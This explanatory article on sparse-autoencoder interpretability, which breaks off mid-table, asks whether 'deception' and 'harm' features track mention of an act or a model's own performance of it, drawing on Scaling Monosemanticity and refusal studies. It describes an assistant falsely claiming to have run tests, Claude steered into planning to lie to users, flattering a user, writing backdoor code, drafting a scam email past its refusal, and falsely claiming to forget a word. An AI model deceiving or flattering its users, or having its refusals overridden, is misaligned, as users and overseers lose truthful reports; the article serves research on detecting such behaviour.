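# Deception and Harm Features in Language Models: Telling the Mention of an Act from Its Performance

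## Describing an act and doing it: what a feature's label leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces (tokens) and predicts the next one. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which make up the model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers try to work out what this activity represents, often using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers, or more often a second language model, then give each feature a short label such as "errors in code" or "deception".

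In 2024, Anthropic reported features with labels like "deception". Such features interest people who work on AI safety, because a feature that fired whenever a model lied would be a useful alarm. But a model can also deal with lies without lying, for example when it summarises a fraud trial, writes a crime story or turns down a request to mislead somebody. The label "deception" does not specify whether the feature fires on this material, on the model's own lies or on both, and the usual way of producing labels cannot determine which.

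### From words to acts

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The word "lies" refers to lies in "Lies hurt people", but to itself in "'Lies' has four letters". The distinction matters for software that screens text. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applied it to the classification of online comments, where someone who repeats an insult to object to it can set off the same filter as the insult. Earlier work on toxic comments had found such false alarms, for example a remark by someone who had deleted a comment that called a group of people dumb.

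Interpretability research needs a wider version of the distinction because it is concerned with acts. The sentence "The contractor lied about the tests" uses the word "lied" in the ordinary way, but writing it is not in itself a lie. In this wider sense, mention is any appearance of an act that the model is not performing. Enactment is the model performing the act, in its own output or actions.

Suppose that a coding assistant has the job of running some tests on a program, does not run them, and reports that it did. The same lie can turn up in eight situations:

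1. The word named: "In the phrase 'a lie about the tests', the word 'lie' is a noun."
2. Lying discussed: "Developers who lie about having run the tests cost their teams weeks of work."
3. A lie quoted: "The contractor wrote, 'I ran the tests and they all passed', but he had run none."
4. A lie in fiction: "'I ran the tests and they all passed,' said Mara, and hoped that nobody would open the log."
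5. A lie noticed in the user: "You say that you ran the tests, but the log you pasted shows no run."
6. An instruction to lie: "Tell the client that you ran the tests and they all passed, even though you didn't."
7. A refusal to lie: "I can't tell the client that the tests passed, because I haven't run them."
8. A lie told by the model: "I ran the tests and they all passed."

Only the last of these is enactment, and it is also the only sentence with no trace of dishonesty in its wording. The same words appear in the quoted lie and the fictional one, and an honest assistant would also write them after a real test run. The sentence is false because, according to the earlier record, the model never ran the tests. Whether the model also intended to deceive depends on what it represents about that record. A fair test of a deception feature therefore needs a contrast set, meaning examples that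 match in topic and wording and differ only in whether the act takes place. Here the pair would be "I ran the tests and they all passed" written after a test run and the same sentence written without one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take the model's activity at one layer, for one token, as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $D$ numbers. An SAE has two parts. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes how strongly each feature fires:

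$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature number $i$. The row $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ holds $D$ learned weights, which pick out a direction in the activity, and $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset that works as a threshold. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so that a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the features:

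$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the learned direction that feature $i$ adds to the sum. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, plus a penalty on total feature strength that pushes most features to zero on any one token. This objective has no term for whether a statement is true, who is speaking, or who does what.

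Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The features could therefore miss up to 35% of the variance, and that part might contain information about the model's own lying. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also warns that the features an SAE finds may not be exhaustive.

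The two formulas also show that "a feature for deception" can mean two things. The encoder detects a pattern in the activity, and the decoder adds a direction that later layers can use. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call these roles reading and writing, and point out that a feature may carry an interpretable signal in only one of them. In principle, a feature could detect talk of deception but add a direction that has little to do with deceiving anyone.

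### Steering, attribution and probes

Researchers can find out what a feature does by changing it while the model runs, which is called steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) replaces the feature's strength $f_i$ with $f_i + s \cdot f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the strength of the most active feature on the prompt and $s$ is a factor the experimenter chooses. Researchers can also clamp a feature, which means fixing it at a set value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature to zero (ablation) shows what the output loses without it.

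Ablating thousands of features one by one takes a lot of computation, and attribution offers a cheaper estimate. Pick two candidate next tokens, $a$ and $b$, and let $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ be the scores that the model gives them. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$A_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_a - \ell_b)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_a - \ell_b)$ measures how small changes in the activity affect the gap between the two scores, so $A_i$ estimates how much of the gap is due to the feature.

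Attribution matters because how strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to how much it influences the output. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared "Sacramento" with "Albany" as answers. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California ranked only 70th and 97th by strength on the prompt, but both were among the five features whose removal changed the answer most. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten most influential, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is still a reason not to treat a list of active features as an account of what the model is doing.

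Unlike an SAE, a probe starts from labelled examples, such as true and false statements. Researchers train a simple classifier on the model's activity to tell them apart. A linear probe computes $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$, with learned weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$, and gives one answer if the result is above zero and the other if it is below. *Steering LLMs?* treats an SAE as a large set of such probes whose labels nobody knows yet. An SAE can reveal distinctions that its users did not think of, while a probe lets them choose the examples, which is an advantage only if they choose well. A probe trained on quoted lies and neutral text may end up detecting the topic of lying instead of the act.

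### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features come without labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of having GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then score the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presented an open version for SAE features, which has the following steps:

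Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public corpus. They then select excerpts on which the feature is active. Many projects use only the excerpts that activate it most strongly, but Paulo and colleagues found that this produces concise labels that fail to cover the feature's weaker firing. An explainer model, in their case Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short summary of what they have in common, which becomes the label. A scorer model then uses the label to predict where the feature fires. In the original method, simulation, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, a test that takes less compute, it predicts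 only whether the feature fires on each excerpt, and the set includes excerpts on which it does not fire.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows the result of such a process for feature 5231 of an SAE that Joseph Bloom published for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the feature "phrases related to deception and dishonesty". The feature's entry is based on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The feature is active on 0.391% of tokens, or roughly 12,300 tokens in a sample of that size.

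The same entry lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely, starting with "falsely", "claims" and "facts", followed by "fictitious", "billing" and "accounting". These words read like a news report about fraud, and a person committing the fraud would be unlikely to use "falsely". The feature's label fits a discussion of lying (2), a quoted lie (3) and a lie told by the model (8). The token list fits the first two better than the third, though a list of single tokens is weak evidence either way.

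Scoring a label on a corpus of web pages does not show whether the feature fires when the model itself lies. One feature might fire in the first seven situations but not when the model lies, while another fires in all eight. Both would get the same top-activating examples, the same label and the same high score, because the model is only processing other people's text. Web pages do contain real lies, such as those in fake reviews, but the pages' writers tell those lies. The model's own lies would enter the corpus only if somebody added transcripts of them, including the context that led up to each lie. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that contained no dialogues in the human-and-assistant format.

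A feature that fired only on the model's own lies would get no label, because it would never fire on the corpus. In one large SAE, 15% of the features did not fire once in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, though most of these were presumably silent for more ordinary reasons, such as a subject missing from the sample. An SAE trained on web text is also unlikely to learn a feature for something that the text does not contain.

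A sprinkling of enacted cases would hardly help, as an argument by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, makes clear. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The method of Bills and colleagues scores the label on ten excerpts, five with the strongest firing and five drawn at random. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random excerpts exposes the mistake is

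$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When $p$ is small, the label will nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about half of what it covers. If we replaced "2001" with enacted lies, and one excerpt in 100,000 contained such a lie, the chance of catching a label that wrongly included them would be about 1 in 20,000.

Huang and colleagues also measured how misleading the scores can be. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and wrote new test sentences for each. The neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. SAE features get better scores than neurons, so these figures may not apply to them directly, but the argument about sampling applies to any part of a model that researchers label in this way.

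The excerpts are also only 32 tokens long. An explainer model cannot distinguish the assistant's lie about the tests from an honest report, because the evidence may be hundreds of tokens earlier. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on features that depend on longer contexts.

Labels can be inaccurate even for more ordinary concepts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper, compared one automatic label with the feature's top activations and found it partly inaccurate, because the feature seemed to respond to verbs that take a body part as an argument. One remedy is to treat a label as a guess and try to disprove it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts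 written for the purpose, which produces better labels than generating them in a single pass. The same procedure could distinguish mentioning an act from performing it, provided that the test prompts include situations in which the model actually lies.

### Why one feature might serve both roles

A label therefore does not establish that a feature fires when the model performs the act, although the feature may do so. A language model learns from text full of people who lie, and representing that Mara is hiding something helps it predict her next line. When the model itself lies, it also produces one likely token after another, and it may use the same concept. If so, a feature that the SAE learned entirely from mentions of lying would still fire when the model lies.

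Templeton and colleagues noticed that features often respond both to abstract discussion of a thing and to concrete instances of it. Their feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, fired on discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that had them. They hope that an SAE trained on text that discusses safety problems might therefore also detect the problems themselves, though they describe the observation as very preliminary. Moreover, flawed code in a prompt is someone else's work, so a feature's response to it does not show that the feature would respond when the model writes flawed code itself.

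Steering tests more directly whether a feature helps produce an act or only detects it. One feature fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum on correct code made Claude produce an error message for a nonexistent bug. Clamping it far below zero on faulty code made Claude give the output the code would have had without the bug. The feature therefore affects what Claude writes as well as detecting errors. But an error message reports a bug, so producing one is closer to noticing a lie than to telling one. The vulnerability feature is better evidence that a feature can help produce the act itself, because clamping it to five times its maximum made Claude write insecure code. This result still doesn't show whether the feature contributes when Claude writes insecure code unprompted.

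Other measurements suggest that detection and production often occur in different features. Arad and colleagues gave two scores to each of several thousand features in two Gemma 2 models. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens associated with it in the model's vocabulary. The output score measures how much steering with the feature promotes those associated tokens. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had a low input score and a high output score, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

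Using a different test, Paulo and colleagues also found that features whose labels predicted their firing well tended slightly to have effects that were harder to explain. They describe one feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but they could find no simple description of the text that activates it. A label based on that text would be a bad guide to what the feature does.

These results do not refute a shared concept. Both scores in the Gemma study depend on lists of single tokens, which suit a word like "hair" much better than an abstract idea like deceit. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, and the middle of the network is where Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features. The claim that one feature covers both a lie in fiction (4) and a lie told by the model (8) is still a hypothesis, and each feature needs its own test. If a feature does cover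 both, an alarm built on it will go off for novelists and fraud reporters as well as for a lying model. Otherwise, an inactive feature is no evidence that the model is honest.

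## Deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's public models, in May 2024. Anthropic also posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026. The researchers applied three SAEs to the model's middle layer. The model had already been trained as an assistant, but the SAEs' training text contained no assistant conversations.

Nobody can read 34 million features one at a time, so the researchers searched for the ones related to safety. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at which features fired most strongly on it. Sometimes they used a set of prompts and kept only the features that fired on all of them and not on contrasting prompts. Claude models wrote some of these prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. But such examples only mention pretending, so a search based on them finds features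 that fire on mentions and would miss a feature that fired only while Claude itself was pretending.

The SAEs may not have contained a feature for Claude's own lies to users. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion working features. The largest SAE had about 12 million, and its other features never fired in a large sample. Claude's own lies to users did not occur in the training text.

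### What the strongest examples contain

The four published features that matter most here are labeled "influence / manipulation", "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "secrecy or discreetness". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when a system that behaved well while it was weak turns against the people in charge of it.

For each feature, Templeton and colleagues printed five excerpts from the 20 texts on which it fired most strongly. The texts came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two large public collections. Of the 20 excerpts printed in total, ten appear from their format to be forum comments and ten to be film or television subtitles.

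| Feature | Forum comments | Subtitles | One of the excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and manipulation | 3 | 2 | How to get back on a bureau chief's good side |
| Treacherous turns | 4 | 1 | A company that uses a bait-and-switch to acquire another |
| Biding time and hiding strength | 0 | 5 | A character who has waited years for revenge |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 3 | 2 | A man who could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym |

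All 20 examples are mentions. Nine of the ten forum comments discuss the behaviour (2). The tenth says readers don't have to tell anyone what they did, which is closer to an instruction (6), though it recommends silence rather than lying. The subtitles are mostly fiction (4), but one or two lines may come from documentaries.

Even in the fiction, hardly anyone is deceiving the person they are talking to. The character who has been biding his time for revenge says so aloud, presumably not to his intended victim. Another speaker suspects that a woman might be planning to abandon him once things go her way. The excerpts for treacherous turns cover subjects such as a prosecutor who can go back on his word and online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market, and none is about an AI.

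Some features also have different labels in the main text and the appendix. The feature called "treacherous turns" in the main text appears in the appendix as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which is broader and less alarming. Another feature is labeled as an act in the main text, "Developing biological weapons", but as talk about it in the appendix, "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons".

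The appendix also lists a feature for "People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done". It would be an obvious candidate for detecting the coding assistant that falsely claims to have run its tests, but the paper gives only the feature's label and reports no experiment with it.

### Steering Claude towards deception

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature, they replaced its strength in the SAE's reconstruction and left unchanged the part of the activity that the SAE could not reconstruct. In the notation used earlier, the new activity is

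$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(k\,m_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the highest strength that feature $i$ reached on the SAE's training text, and $k$ is the multiple the experimenter chose. If the feature was inactive, clamping it to 5 times its maximum adds $5\,m_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The researchers generally clamped features at every token.

When the researchers set the secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret in its scratchpad, a space where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This is the paper's most direct link between one of the four features and the model's own conduct. Although the printed excerpts are about other people's secrets, raising the feature changed what Claude itself planned to do. The researchers also tried a cruder method, steering with the difference in activity between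 one or two examples of secrecy and contrasting examples, but it did not usefully change Claude's output.

Still, this is a single published example, and a plan to lie is also text about lying. When a model writes that it will hide something from the user, it may be preparing to do so, or it may be writing a first-person story about an assistant with a secret. Amplifying the secrecy feature would make both more likely.

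The same doubt arises with a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, Claude wrote code that opened a port and sent the user's input to it, as a backdoor might. But Claude also added helpful comments and used variable names like "socket_backdoor", which a programmer trying to hide a backdoor would avoid. The code looks more like a textbook example of a backdoor than an attempt to deceive the user.

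A feature for sycophantic praise produced a clearer case of the act itself. Its strongest examples include characters flattering the Emperor Nero and various villains. In the experiment, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying was old. With the feature set to 5 times its maximum, it praised the "new saying" as brilliant and called the user an unmatched genius. The normal reply shows that the model had the correct information, and the steered reply flatters the user directly instead of depicting flattery. The praise was deceitful only if the steered model still represented the saying as old while praising it as new, and the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

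Steering can also make a feature that recognises an act cause the model to perform it. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, one feature activates when Claude reads a scam email, which presumably helps it warn users. Claude normally refused to write an email requesting money, but with the feature set to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude drafted an urgent appeal for $1,000,000.

### A request to forget a word

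In all these experiments, steering caused the bad behaviour. Templeton and colleagues also studied one case in which Claude said something untrue without steering. They asked it to "forget" a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind cannot delete a word from a conversation it is still processing.

One of the features active just before Claude's final response represents internal conflicts and dilemmas. Its strongest examples involve people torn between options, such as someone with mixed feelings about a legal clause. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum before the response led Claude to reveal the word and explain that it could not forget information. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

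The conflict feature might activate because the request itself poses a dilemma by asking for something impossible, whatever Claude goes on to say. Its activity therefore doesn't show that Claude was torn between obeying the user and telling the truth. One could test this by comparing prompts on which Claude falsely claims to have forgotten the word with closely matched prompts on which it admits that it can't. The researchers increased the feature's activation but do not report setting it to zero, so we don't know whether its ordinary activity affected the answer.

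The direction of the effect also makes the conflict feature harder to use as a warning sign of lying. Raising it led the model to answer truthfully, which one would not expect if the feature drove the lie. And because raising either of two quite different features was enough to produce the true answer, the experiment does not show what normally determines which answer the model gives.

The original answer may not have been a lie. Claude may simply have given the reply that usually follows a request to forget something. The steered answer shows that the model could state the truth about its memory, but not that it represented this truth when it claimed to have forgotten the word. The researchers also do not say whether the features for secrecy or manipulation were active at the time.

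### What extreme settings can show

Settings of 2, 5 or 10 times a feature's maximum activation on the SAE's training text push the feature outside the range seen in that text. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go this far to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, whereas they raised only one. They typically used values between −10 and 10. A setting of around 100 usually made Claude produce nonsense, such as a single token repeated endlessly.

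The result at 5 times the maximum shows that later layers of the model can use the secrecy direction to produce a plan to lie, so the model has that ability and the feature is connected to it. The result doesn't show that secrecy at one-fifth of that strength, alongside the features that usually accompany it, has one-fifth of the effect, or any effect. The feature may do nothing below some threshold, or other features may cancel it out.

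Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for hatred and slurs. When they set the feature to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They describe this as forcing the model to do something it has been trained to resist strongly, and do not take it to mean that Claude would say racist things in normal use.

Researchers could test whether a feature contributes to ordinary lying by setting it to zero in a case where Claude lies without steering. If Claude then told the truth, the feature probably contributed to the lie. If Claude still lied, that would be weaker evidence that the feature did not contribute, because other features might carry the same information.

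*Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes early on between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world. The strongest examples are evidence that Claude knows about lies, and the secrecy experiment is evidence that it is capable of lying. Only in the "forget" case did Claude produce an untruth on its own, and it was a mild one. The researchers say they have not shown that any of the features are useful for safety.

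Anthropic was less guarded in its public summary. It said the sycophancy feature meant only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it would be. But it also argued that steering "validates" the features as causes of behaviour, and that they are therefore likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. In October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described the same experiments as qualitative and said that their promising results had led to a hypothesis about steering.

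Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, later repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1, a smaller model with public weights. Steering with a coffee feature changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from cocktails to coffee. But the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. Steering tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

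Anthropic's later tests found that feature settings between −5 and 5 did little damage to Claude's score on a general knowledge benchmark. Ronge and colleagues also question what this result proves, since a feature that hardly affects the model could pass the same test. A setting that does affect the model may change more than the experimenter intended. Goyal and Daumé, of the University of Maryland, note that tests of whether steering changes only the intended property remain limited. A secrecy setting that makes Claude lie might also make it more dramatic or more inclined to tell stories, and a single transcript would not show which change came first.

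### Questions about Claude itself

In an experiment without steering, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude four questions about itself: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" Each prompt ended where Claude's answer would begin. The researchers collected the features that fired most strongly across the four prompts and removed any that also fired on a question about the weather.

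The list of 12 features starts with one for people who say "I'm fine" or give some other positive but insincere reply. Another represents an AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity, and another is about entrapment or confinement. Others concern ghosts and souls, robots, fictional characters who realise that they are fictional, and quotation marks and reported speech.

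Templeton and colleagues offer a less alarming explanation of this list than reading it as a confession. The model may use a feature about harmful AI when it explains that it is trained to be harmless, and features about emotions when it says that it has none. A denial contains the idea it denies, just as the refusal to lie (7) contains the idea of lying. The list gives this explanation some support because it also includes a feature for statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions. Similarly, people often answer "How are you doing?" insincerely, and the model needs to represent that convention to understand the question, whether or not its own reply is sincere.

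The weather question is a weak control for separating these readings. It rules out features that fire on any question to an assistant, but it differs from the other four questions in both its topic and whom it is about. One could instead compare "How do you feel?" with the same question put to a robot in a film or to a human patient. If the feature for dangerous AI fired just as strongly for the robot, it would reflect the topic of thinking machines and be weak evidence about Claude's view of itself.

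A related steering experiment gives better evidence that the model applies such concepts to itself. One feature fired on dialogue and the idea of an assistant, and its strongest examples included interviews and lines spoken by game characters. Clamping it to −2 times its maximum made Claude answer "Who are you?" by saying it was a person there to help. So a feature that the SAE had learned from depictions of other speakers affected how Claude presented itself. The answer was false, but nothing suggests it was meant to mislead anyone.

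### One feature for discussions and instances

Templeton and colleagues consider it a strength that one feature can respond to both discussion of a thing and the thing itself. They were also encouraged by how features responded to images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. Their backdoor feature fired on discussions of backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

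For an alarm, the same property is a weakness. Suppose that a deception feature fires on a conversation, and that the conversation contains either mention or enactment. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it was enactment are

$$\frac{P(\text{enactment}\mid\text{fires})}{P(\text{mention}\mid\text{fires})} = \frac{P(\text{fires}\mid\text{enactment})}{P(\text{fires}\mid\text{mention})} \times \frac{P(\text{enactment})}{P(\text{mention})}$$

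If the feature covers both equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the alarm doesn't change the odds. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 100 mentioned deception and the model deceived the user in one in 10,000, about 99% of the alarms would then come from mentions. The better the feature generalises from talk about deception to deception itself, the closer that fraction gets to 1.

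A larger SAE might split a general deception feature into one for talk about deception and one for the act. This is called feature splitting, and it happened with San Francisco, which had one feature in the smallest of the three SAEs, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But an SAE could hardly learn the split between talk and act from text that didn't include the model's own conversations. Templeton and colleagues warn that results could change if an SAE grouped fine-grained concepts about dishonesty differently, though they had seen no sign of this.

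Ronge and colleagues also argue that features covering both abstract and concrete forms of an idea are bound to overlap, and that nothing in an SAE's training limits how similar two features may be. Two features could each have a sensible label with no clear boundary between them. In that case, a label that mentions lying would not show which of several neighbouring features, if any, tracks the act of lying.

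### Naming a feature after its strongest examples

Soon after publication, a LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected to the names given to features. Templeton and colleagues had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the Golden Gate Bridge label fitted about 1,000 of the texts on which that feature fired. The label fitted the strongest activations very well, but the post's author pointed out that, by the same ratings, the typical text on which the feature was active had nothing to do with the bridge. The author compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", and estimated by eye from the published graph that it suited fewer than 10% of activations.

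An alarm that shut a system down whenever a "code error" feature fired would also shut it down for many things that were not errors. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss some real errors. A deception feature has this problem as well as the difficulty of telling mention from enactment, because weak activity may not concern deception at all.

A commenter who had worked with the author replied that the strength of activity matters, since removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues also expect very weak activations to mean little. This is a fair defence of the bridge label, but it helps less with deception. The same commenter suggested that deception might be represented by weak activity in several features at once, which a high threshold would discard. Templeton and colleagues published detailed ratings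 of this kind for only four features, all with simple subjects such as the bridge or transport, and not for secrecy, manipulation or biding time.

The post also checked whether the different SAEs found the same features. Of the 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest SAE, the author could match only seven to a feature listed for the largest. A feature for betrayal and double-crossing had no match. A commenter gave 80% odds that at least some of the missing features existed in the larger SAE and had just been left off the list.

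Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to measure the opposite error, in which a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. They did a basic check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature activated strongly each time. A similar check for deception would need cases in which the model was known to be lying.

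## Harm features when a model refuses

Refusals are easier to check than lies, because readers can usually tell from a model's reply whether it refused. Templeton and colleagues examined one refusal by Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked it how to synthesize methamphetamine, started its answer with the word "I", and ranked its features by how much each contributed to "cannot" as the next word. The top feature was a general harm feature, which fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

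### How a harm feature contributes to "cannot"

The ranking uses the attribution formula from the first section. Here $a$ is "cannot" and $b$ is the alternative that it competes with. Templeton and colleagues sometimes use a specific word as the alternative and sometimes the average score of all tokens, and they don't specify which they used for this question. With a specific word, the gap between the two scores fixes the odds between them:

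$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}$$

Removing feature $i$ should therefore multiply the odds by about $e^{-A_i}$. If the harm feature had a strength of 6 and each unit widened the gap by 0.5, its attribution would be 3, and removing it would make the odds of "cannot" about 20 times lower. These numbers are invented because the paper gives only the feature's rank.

Attribution only estimates the effect of removing a feature. On two other prompts, it correlated with the measured effect at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for the features' strength. Templeton and colleagues don't report removing features for the methamphetamine question or steering with the general harm feature, so the evidence for that feature's role in the refusal rests on the attribution estimate.

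This result is still what one would expect, because a model has to distinguish this question from one about making soap in order to refuse the first and answer the second, and a feature for harmful content represents that difference. The feature is then highly active while the model is behaving well. An alarm based on it would go off whenever Claude refused a request for a drug recipe, and an engineer who set the feature to zero to make Claude safer might remove one of the causes of its refusals.

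Other features for harmful content can instead overcome a refusal at extreme settings, as the scam email feature did with Claude. Perhaps that feature carries information about how scam emails read, which helps in writing one, while the general harm feature carries something closer to a judgement. The published experiments don't test this.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its own refusal. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models receive each user message in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. The researchers compared the model's activity at the last token of the message with its activity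 at the last token of the template. At both points, the model has read the whole request.

Leaving out the closing template tokens made the models refuse less often. The refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. This suggested that refusal forms mainly at the template tokens, after the model has processed the request.

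To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is a trading strategy. For each request, they checked whether the activity was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or for accepted harmless ones. At the end of the message, the requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, while at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused.

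The researchers then computed one direction at each position by subtracting averages:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}} \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted}}$$

The averages for the harmfulness direction, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}$, come from the end of the message, and those for the refusal direction, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{refuse}}$, come from the end of the template. When either direction was added to Llama 3's activity at the best layer for that direction, the model refused harmless requests, 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

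Since both directions can cause refusals, this experiment doesn't show that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction thus led to a refusal in one experiment and to "Certainly" in the other, which wouldn't happen if it merely promoted the words of a refusal.

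The researchers did not apply the two directions in the same way. The refusal direction had almost no effect when applied to the request alone, so they applied it to every token, including the template. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. They also had to word the question differently for different models, and the models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. The researchers call their result an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger models.

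*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly divides SAE features into those specific to particular kinds of harm and those common to many kinds. The common ones had a stronger effect on refusal, so the paper treats them as refusal features and the specific ones as harm features that help to activate them. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial might activate a harm feature on the word "bomb", which would then trigger the refusal features. According to Zhao and colleagues, these harm features often correspond to dangerous words in the prompt, so they may respond to little more than the mention of something dangerous.

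### Three things that "harm" can mean

A feature labelled "harm" might indicate that the request is harmful, that the model is refusing, or that the model is producing something harmful. Which of these it tracks depends on how it behaves across cases like these:

| Case | Harmful request | Model refuses | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug recipe requested and refused | Yes | Yes | No |
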